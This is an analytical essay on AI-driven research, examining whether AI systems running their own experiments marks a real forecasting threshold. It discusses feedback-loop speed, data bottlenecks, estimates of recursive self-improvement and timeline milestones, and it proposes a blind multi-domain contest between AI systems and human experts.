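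A round of real experiments can take weeks. According to Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, researchers who test treatments in mice can rarely complete a cycle in under two to four weeks for less than $1,000. Ginkgo's six rounds of protein synthesis took six months, although GPT-5 needed only about an hour for its part of each cycle.

A faster test would help the chemists much more than a faster designer. If a blood test gave results in 5 days instead of 29, a round would take 6 days and the loop would run five times as fast. Design would then take up a sixth of each round, so making it instant would speed up the loop by another 20%.

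Running more experiments at once can reduce the number of rounds, though each round takes just as long. At 30 days each, the 10 tests that locate the temperature at which a reagent breaks down would take 300 days in sequence. If the chemists run 31 evenly spaced tests at once, they narrow the range to 1/32 of its original width, and a second batch of 31 narrows it to 1/1,024. They finish in 60 days, but they pay for 62 tests instead of 10.

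Running experiments in parallel helps less when each one depends on the result of the last. Ross King's group aims for its Genesis system to control 1,000 tiny bioreactors and run 1,000 closed-loop cycles a day, according to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). If each reactor completes one cycle a day, Genesis could test 1,000 separate hypotheses a day, but ten experiments that must be done in sequence would still take ten days.

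A program can also save time by choosing better experiments. If each round takes 30 days and better choices cut the number of rounds from 12 to 6, the project takes 180 days instead of 360.

### Slow, costly and noisy results

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) describes the feedback from biomedical experiments as sparse, delayed and noisy. In mathematics and in automated searches for better computer programs, a computer can check a candidate using almost no resources, often immediately. Methods that produce and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biology, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

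A program that produces one working idea in every 10,000 tries can still make progress in mathematics if it can check all 10,000 in an afternoon. If each check were instead a $1,000 experiment, each success would cost about $10 million.

Noise slows learning further because it increases the number of measurements needed. Suppose a new drug shrinks tumours by 5 percentage points more than the old one, while results for individual mice vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. With n mice on each drug, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/n). The chemists need 32 mice on each drug to reduce it to 2.5 points, half the size of the effect. To detect an effect half as large with the same confidence, they would need four times as many mice.

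A mistake can waste more experiments when results take longer. If results take 30 days and the program starts a new experiment every day, it will have started about 30 more before the first result can reveal a false assumption. The program could instead wait for each result, but the laboratory would then sit idle.

An accurate result can also leave the main question open. A drug that works in mice may fail in people, and R&D World's *Only 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials get approved* puts the failure rate in clinical development at roughly 90%. Jonas Béal of Owkin, a company that uses AI to look for drugs, told the magazine that new ideas are fairly cheap but validating them is expensive. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that people or software still have to interpret the results of a physical test, a step the A-Lab got wrong with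 its X-ray patterns.

A Stanford system called the Virtual Biotech shows that AI can speed up the analysis of clinical trials much more than the trials themselves. Its agents catalogued about 50,000 trials in less than a week, a job that might take people years, according to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* They found that drugs aimed at genes switched on mainly in particular cell types were 48% more likely to reach the market than drugs with broader targets. If 10% of drugs with broad targets succeed, and the pattern holds for new drugs, about 15% of the more specific ones would succeed, and a company would need to test about seven drugs for each success instead of ten. That would be a large saving, but each of the seven would still need years of trials. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, the project's own page, describes its analyses as hypotheses that need further testing.

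So far, AI systems have closed the loop mostly where results are easy to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey that defines a closed loop strictly, counts only nine systems that qualify, and seven of them rely on a mechanical check or one that a computer can run. Outside physical experiments had confirmed the loop in only one system, CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 that predates the use of language models for this work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up different fields at different rates for the same reason, perhaps starting with formal and theoretical subjects.

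### Forethought's data bottlenecks

AI progress might stall for lack of data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this possibility for a *software intelligence explosion*, a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster inside a data centre while computing power stays roughly constant.

Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. For the chemists, greater quantity would mean another 50,000 reactions like those already in their file. Better quality would mean examples of the same kind of work by more skilful chemists. Wider coverage would mean data on something the file lacks, such as how to operate a new machine.

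Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to hold back a software explosion, because better software by definition gets the same ability from less computing and data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. It expects more trouble from quality because of the *human-quality ceiling*, its term for roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things experts have made. Below the ceiling, a developer can improve its data by filtering out bad text or paying skilled people to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models.

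Once AI systems surpass the best human experts, they can no longer improve by copying them, so they have to construct better data themselves. They might think about a problem for a long time, write out a better solution than any in their training data, and train the next model on it. They might also set problems that nobody has solved but whose answers are easy to check. Forethought thinks this will work but will be harder than extracting data from people.

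AlphaGo Zero trained on moves that its search had improved, and that search used the exact rules of Go. In chemistry, however, some of the data a system needs to exceed its creators' ability has to come from new experiments.

Today's models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such literature will exist, and the system may understand it less well than the transformer. This coverage problem is the *paradigm tax*. The system could write a paper about its invention and train its successor on it, but current models learn too little from a single paper; they are trained on something like 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. The system would instead have to write a large and varied body of examples, and models often learn less from synthetic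 text than from human text.

### Whether the slowdown would stop the acceleration

Forethought concludes that these problems would slow a software explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they would slow each stage by about the same proportion. It would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long. In its example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 month to get from there to superintelligence. If data problems make both steps take 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

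The arithmetic is right, but it only covers delays that multiply the length of each step. A physical experiment may add a fixed wait instead. The table extends the example to a third step and compares the two kinds of delay:

| Months needed | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Each step takes 50% longer | 6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Each step includes a 6-month wait | 10 | 7 | 6.25 |

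If each step includes a fixed six-month wait, the steps still get shorter, but none can take less than six months. The conclusion therefore depends on whether AI can shorten the wait as it improves. It often can in AI research, for example by learning more from smaller training runs, but it has much less control over how fast a tumour grows in a mouse.

The handicap could also grow from one stage to the next, if human literature still helps with the first new technique but not with the third. In the example above, the second step would stop being faster than the first once its handicap was four times as large as the first's. Forethought also considers the opposite possibility, that passing the human-quality ceiling could remove a slowdown. Improving data may get steadily harder on the way up to that ceiling, in which case the difficulty has already slowed past progress.

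The claim applies only after AI systems match human AI researchers. Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay that point, since there is plenty of code but little data that demonstrates good research judgment. Consistent with this, agents made poor choices when Kirgis and colleagues gave them open-ended questions.

### Learning as efficiently as people

To extend its argument from AI research to the rest of the economy, Forethought also assumes that an AI system will design a learning algorithm at least as *sample-efficient* as people, meaning one that needs no more examples than a person does. Human brains show that such learning is possible. For example, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving company Waymo needed, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence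 race*.

That comparison overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. It shows that someone can learn to drive quickly after long and varied preparation, but not how to build such a learner or how soon anyone could.

Forethought lists several ways AI systems could learn from less data: better training algorithms, better learning from a model's prompt or memory, synthetic data, and a new approach. It admits that nobody knows how much language model training has improved in this respect. Learning from the prompt looks more promising, given how few moves GPT-6 Astra needed in ARC-AGI-3, but those games gave it noiseless results.

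An algorithm developed on digital tasks would also have to work outside them. Forethought points out that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same training method can master both games. Similarly, the transformer was designed for text but also works for images and robot control. This is a good reason to expect the method to transfer, but the system would still need observations of each new subject.

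A reader of the essay suggested that a software explosion may be impossible until AI is about as sample-efficient as people, because researchers have to update their judgment from only a few examples as a field changes. If so, AI couldn't rely on the explosion to become sample-efficient. Forethought expects people to at first keep doing the parts of AI research where data is scarce, while AI makes up for its weaknesses with speed, numbers and constant testing.

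Forethought thinks the data for most jobs would then be quick to gather. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, though companies may refuse to share their records. Such recordings would teach a system what people already know how to do, but not the results of experiments nobody has run.

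### The argument over physical limits

Better sample efficiency does little when there is no data to learn from. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise because in most cases it doesn't exist. General superintelligence would then depend on using AI in the real world, which is slow and expensive. The essay credits versions of this view to Herbie Bradley, who also suggested the division into quantity, quality and coverage, and to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

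Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, argues that biology is short of instruments. The best way to study a white blood cell is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once, but a single measurement can't track how a living cell senses and corrects its course as it chases bacteria. He says every tool in molecular biology can do at most two of three things: work quickly, measure many variables and leave the cell alive. Snapshots of many cells allow some guesses about how one cell changes, but no analysis can recover measurements that nobody took. AI might help design better instruments, but someone would still have to build and test them.

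AI research faces a similar limit because its experiments use computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. It is unknown how far extra thinking can replace experiments, and the one attempt to measure this that the paper cites was inconclusive.

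The usual reply is that a system with better inference needs fewer trials. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a program that keeps several hypotheses and picks the experiments that best distinguish them. On three benchmarks, the program recovered more of the correct mechanisms than earlier methods did, with fewer experiments. Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026) reports that in a test on human genes, agents that saw the results of each round found 166–185% more of the target genes than random selection did. However, random selection is a weak baseline, and Owkin was reporting on its own work.

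These methods fail if the right explanation isn't among the hypotheses. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) warns that current systems give no reliable signal when this happens, so a program could spend months choosing between wrong theories.

Simulation could make more trials unnecessary. Zitnik Lab published a paper in *Cell* in September on *biomedical world models*, AI systems that simulate how a biological system changes after an intervention. A good simulation could rule out thousands of poor candidates before anyone tests them in mice. But the candidates worth discovering are often unlike any that its developers had measured, and, like the chemists' simulator, it could be wrong about those.

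Another response is to accept that biology needs enormous numbers of trials and make them cheaper. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects robots to keep laboratories running day and night, turning trial and error into an industrial process. This could shorten the gaps between experiments, but it wouldn't make the experiments themselves faster.

The sceptics are right that some experiments have no substitute, but a project that needs fewer of them still finishes sooner.

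### Whether AI research can feed its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues have estimated how strong the loop in AI research is now. They ask whether it could produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI alone is enough to make AI progress speed up, with no increase in human researchers or training compute. In their model, this requires

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

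They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The first factor is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. The product passes 1 only if the second factor is above 1/6.5, which means each point on the index must add at least about 15% to research effort.

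Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, such tools had almost no effect on engineers' productivity, and Claude has gained 16 points on the index since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

At 9%, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6% to research effort, which leads to a further efficiency gain of about 0.6%, then one of about 0.35%. This loop adds a good deal to progress, but without new inputs the gains shrink toward zero.

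The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the true value has been rising. The first factor is also uncertain, and they cite another estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still only triples, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

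An acceleration could also begin and then fade. Suppose two processes each take half the computing needed to train a model, and AI agents can improve only one of them. Once that process needs almost no computing, the total has fallen by about half, and improving the process further saves very little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents that improve algorithms to robots that pick the low-hanging apples first.

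Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities, mostly in tasks that are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics.

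## Whether self-directed experiment is a real threshold

To speed up research on AI or anything else, many AI systems will have to run their own experiments. A forecaster might therefore treat self-directed experiment as a threshold, which a system crosses when it surpasses its creators' technical ability through observations it chose, in a domain whose rules nobody gave it.

AlphaFold doesn't qualify, because people chose the measurements it learned from, and neither does AlphaGo Zero, because its designers gave it the rules of Go. The word "through" excludes cases in which the system would have done just as well without the results of its experiments. For example, if the chemists' program proposed the 80% recipe on its first day, before the robot had run any reactions, it would have beaten its creators with knowledge it already had.

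The claim also has to specify whom the system must outperform, and on how many tasks. On a loose reading, it has to beat one designer at one task, while on a strict reading it has to beat the whole team that built it at most of the technical tasks in a field.

The part about rules is harder to define. Physicists have known the equations that govern how atoms bond since the 1920s, so in a sense someone could give the program the rules of chemistry. But no computer can solve those equations accurately enough to predict the yield of a real reaction. The claim makes more sense if it covers any domain where the easiest way to find out a result is to observe it. That would include AI research, even though people wrote the training code.

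### What a forecaster needs from a threshold

Turing's atomic pile has a useful kind of threshold. If 100 neutrons each produce 0.99 new ones on average, fewer than one is left after 500 rounds. If they each produce 1.01, there are about 14,500. The threshold is useful because a small difference in the pile determines whether the reaction dies out or grows, instruments can detect when the pile crosses it, and a heap of ordinary rock never reaches it.

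To be useful to a forecaster, a milestone for AI should mark a change in what comes next, be recognizable when it happens, and exclude trivial cases. Cunningham and colleagues proposed a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, a product greater than 1. It does well on the first criterion but badly on the second, because nobody can yet measure the product accurately.

On the loose reading, self-directed experiment is not a real threshold, because trivial programs meet it. A few lines of code that halve the temperature range after each test will find the point at which the reagent breaks down, which none of the ten chemists knew. The code selected its own tests and nobody gave it the answer, but it has no skill in chemistry.

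### The case for the threshold

The chemists' program can learn something from the result of its 501st reaction even if no living chemist could advise it, whereas a model that learns only by copying people has nothing more to learn once it can do everything they can.

Experiments can also correct mistakes that all the experts share. If every chemist thinks water ruins a certain reaction, a model trained on their papers will repeat the mistake. A 90% yield from a wet flask would show they are wrong, provided the measurement is more reliable than the A-Lab's X-ray analysis was. The data may also improve as the system does. If this happens in laboratories as it did in DeepMind's Atari tests, progress could continue for longer.

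The last argument is about oversight. Developers can inspect a fixed dataset before training and remove, for example, every paper on nerve agents. They can't inspect results that don't exist yet, so a system that runs its own reactions might learn about a poison that no paper describes. This is a good reason for regulators to care who controls the experiments, but a weaker reason to expect a jump in ability. Developers can't fully predict other systems either. AlphaGo Zero's designers knew all the rules it was given and still didn't foresee the new corner sequences it played.

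These arguments give good reason to think that experiments can remove a ceiling on what a system learns. But they don't show how fast the system will improve once the ceiling is gone, which a forecaster wants to know.

### Whether it is necessary or sufficient

AI systems have already surpassed their makers without collecting new data, through transcendence, self-play or other people's measurements. A forecaster who expected superhuman performance only after systems could run their own experiments would not have anticipated it in Go in 2017 or in protein structure prediction in 2020.

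A defender of the threshold can reply that AlphaFold depended on decades of measurements and AlphaGo Zero on exact rules, and that in a field with neither, somebody has to make new observations. This is right, but a person can make them and pass the results on to the system.

Letting the system choose its own experiments speeds up research the most in fields where experiments are very short, such as AI research. AutoScientists finished its 34 five-minute experiments on Karpathy's training code in just under three hours. If a person had spent half an hour choosing each experiment, the same series would have taken about 20 hours. In a mouse study that takes a month, the extra half-hour would make almost no difference.

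Running its own experiments doesn't by itself make a system capable of much either. In Shields and colleagues' reaction game, an optimizer overtook the average expert. Given a robot to run the experiments, it could beat its own programmer at improving that reaction, but it couldn't suggest an ingredient missing from its list or notice that a reagent had gone bad.

The strict reading excludes the optimizer by requiring a system to do better than its whole team at most of the work in a field. This makes the milestone more significant, but mainly by adding breadth, which has little to do with self-directed experiment. A system that capable would be enormously important wherever its data came from.

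How easy an answer is to check may be a better guide to what AI can do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time at some software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, the predicted task length falls to hours or days.

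OpenAI's agents do much worse on ordinary research work. In a November update to its reports on research acceleration, OpenAI estimated that its agents complete 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without help. Agents can run code and read the results in both kinds of work, so self-collected data can't explain the difference. At least part of it is due to how easily results can be checked.

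### People still set the goals

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* objects that current systems rely on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as progress. The point about designing experiments is out of date, at least in AI research, because Claude agents have designed whole series of them. The rest of the objection largely holds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that very little of what its coding agents wrote was high-level planning. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), the agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments.

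OpenAI also asked its staff where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. The Russian news site iXBT reports the answers in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers in safety and in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, said people had come up with all the core ideas. Some who worked on the initial training said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

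The best reply is that human scientists depend on other people too. A doctoral student may work on a question her supervisor chose, with a microscope that a company built and a grant that a committee awarded. If she becomes a better scientist than her supervisor, people still recognize it despite the help she received.

The reply works for instruments, and for broad goals such as "find a cheaper way to make this protein". It works less well for judgment. A good student notices when her supervisor has asked a bad question, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested kept working on weak ideas of their own. The gap may be closing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in *research taste*, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. However, that test used tasks with checkable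 answers, where AI systems usually do best. An OpenAI researcher told the company that he still judged ideas better than the models did, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

### A matter of degree

Ability also varies widely between tasks within one field. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run and 35% of tasks that involve launching one. iXBT reports 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. The last figure matters most here, because whoever builds the test decides what counts as success. Because ability is so uneven, there will be no single day when agents become able to do AI research.

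The threshold is not sharply defined either. It was meant to exclude Go, but playing a game to the end is often the most efficient way to find out who wins, just as running the training code is the most efficient way to find out how good a model is. The two differ mainly in that a game takes almost no compute.

Gradual change can still lead to a sudden effect, as in the atomic pile. For this to happen with AI, each improvement has to help produce the next. AI research has such a mechanism, since a better system may be better at building systems. The chemists' program lacks one, because a recipe with an 80% yield gives them more product but doesn't make the program much better at finding the next recipe.

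Crossing the threshold in one field could still matter for others. Forethought argues that if an AI system doing AI research invented a much better way to learn, that method would probably work in chemistry too. Chemistry would then speed up because of the breakthrough in AI research, and a forecaster would learn little from the date when a program first outdid its makers at chemistry.

### Rival milestones

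Forecasters mostly use milestones other than self-directed experiment. Many resemble the statistician Irving John Good's 1965 idea of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could improve itself and so become better at improving itself. Good's idea doesn't depend on who collects the data, and most later versions don't mention data collection.

Forethought uses the term *AI-human parity* for the point at which a company's AI systems, with no human researchers, would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would with no AI developed after 2020. Forethought gives no date for parity, but expects that people and AI together would then make perhaps ten times as much progress as people alone, because their strengths differ.

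OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company describes it as a system that works under human supervision to advance AI and make it safe, while Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions. This date is a company's target, so it isn't directly comparable with a forecaster's median.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group said its dates had become slightly earlier. Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at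 60% it would arrive in early 2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead was more cautious and gave a 60% chance that it would arrive by January 2030.

The group changed its view sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate (with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible) and attributed most of the speedup to AI. The group now expects a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a company would have little need for human programmers, so the automated coder should arrive no later than the superhuman AI researcher.

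In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

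| Milestone | Current date | Does it require self-collected data? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-human parity | None given | In practice, because no people are left to choose the experiments |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | Probably, though the definition doesn't say so |
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 in April; the November forecast implies 2027 | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | In practice, for the same reason as parity |
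| AGI, as the panel defines it | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | No |

A system could collect its own data while doing research and still have learned its skills from human writing. Forethought expects this at parity with humans. A system can also meet the AGI definition without doing laboratory work by hand, and while failing a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. For a scientist, those tasks could include deciding what to study.

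Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the dates. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, a standard at least as demanding as the panel's AGI. The panel's medians, roughly combined, give about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%). The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and its forecasts allow for a deliberate slowdown. Still, similar odds 22 years apart suggest that the two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving.

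The evidence doesn't settle whether self-directed experiment is a real threshold. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts predict, and that the gap is growing. He uses little data from Anthropic, where METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. Readers therefore can't check whether waiting for experiments is a bottleneck.

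Several of these milestones would be hard to recognize. No company is likely to dismiss its researchers to see whether its AI does as well without them, so parity will remain an estimate. OpenAI will presumably use its own measurements to judge whether it has met its target, as it did with the research intern. The panel will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it has. Self-directed experiment would be easier to recognize, because outsiders could test for it directly.

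### A matched comparison that would count

The test needs four competitors in each domain: the AI system, the team that built it, a team of leading outside experts, and a standard optimizer set up by a competent engineer. The human teams may use ordinary software but no frontier model.

In protein synthesis, for example, each competitor might get six rounds of four plates, with two days to plan each round. All four competitors would use the same robots, stock solutions and ingredients, and have the same budget for ordering more. They would use 96 plates in total, a fifth of the 480 in Ginkgo's six rounds. Their mixtures should share plates, in randomly chosen wells, so that a bad batch of lysate affects everyone equally.

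At the end, each competitor submits one recipe, and an outside laboratory makes all four without knowing whose they are. This prevents favouritism and stops a recipe from winning on a single lucky reading. If repeats vary by 17%, as Ginkgo's eventually did, 32 repeats of each recipe give a standard error of 17 × √(2/32), or about 4%, for the difference between two recipes. That is usually enough to detect a real advantage of 10%.

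One domain isn't enough, because an AI system no better than the experts would win a single contest half the time. It would win five out of five, each in a different domain, only about 3% of the time. The five domains might be protein synthesis, a difficult coupling reaction, a new alloy, training a small language model and a psychology experiment. The organizers should pick problems with no published answer and keep them secret until the start.

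Two extra runs of the AI system would show why it beat the experts, if it did. In one, it must plan all its experiments before seeing any results. In the other, it chooses no experiments and instead receives the results of the experts' experiments, like the Atari network that only watched.

| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The optimizer does as well as the AI system | Ordinary search is enough for these problems, and cheap software could do the work |
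| The AI system beats its creators but not the outside experts | It has exceeded its makers, but the field still does better with people |
| The AI system beats everyone in only one domain | Forecasts for that domain should change, but not forecasts for science in general |
| It wins in most domains, and still wins when it plans everything in advance | Its advantage comes from what it already knew |
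| It wins in most domains, and still wins with the experts' data | It needs new data but doesn't have to choose it |
| It wins in most domains, but in neither extra run | Choosing its own observations made the difference, as the threshold claim requires |
| The experts win in most domains | The system hasn't crossed the threshold on these problems |

Even the best outcome for the AI system would not show that it can choose goals, because the organizers set those. In a further round, each competitor could have an apparatus and a month to produce any result worth publishing. Specialists would grade the papers without knowing who wrote them, unlike the reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. This round would be slower and its grades less reliable, but it would test the judgment that agents have so far lacked.

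A single contest also can't show whether crossing the threshold changes the pace of later progress. To find out, the organizers would have to repeat the contest with each new generation of models, on new problems of similar difficulty. If the AI system's lead over the experts grew no faster than the gap had closed before it overtook them, the crossing would be worth recording but wouldn't justify revising a forecast.
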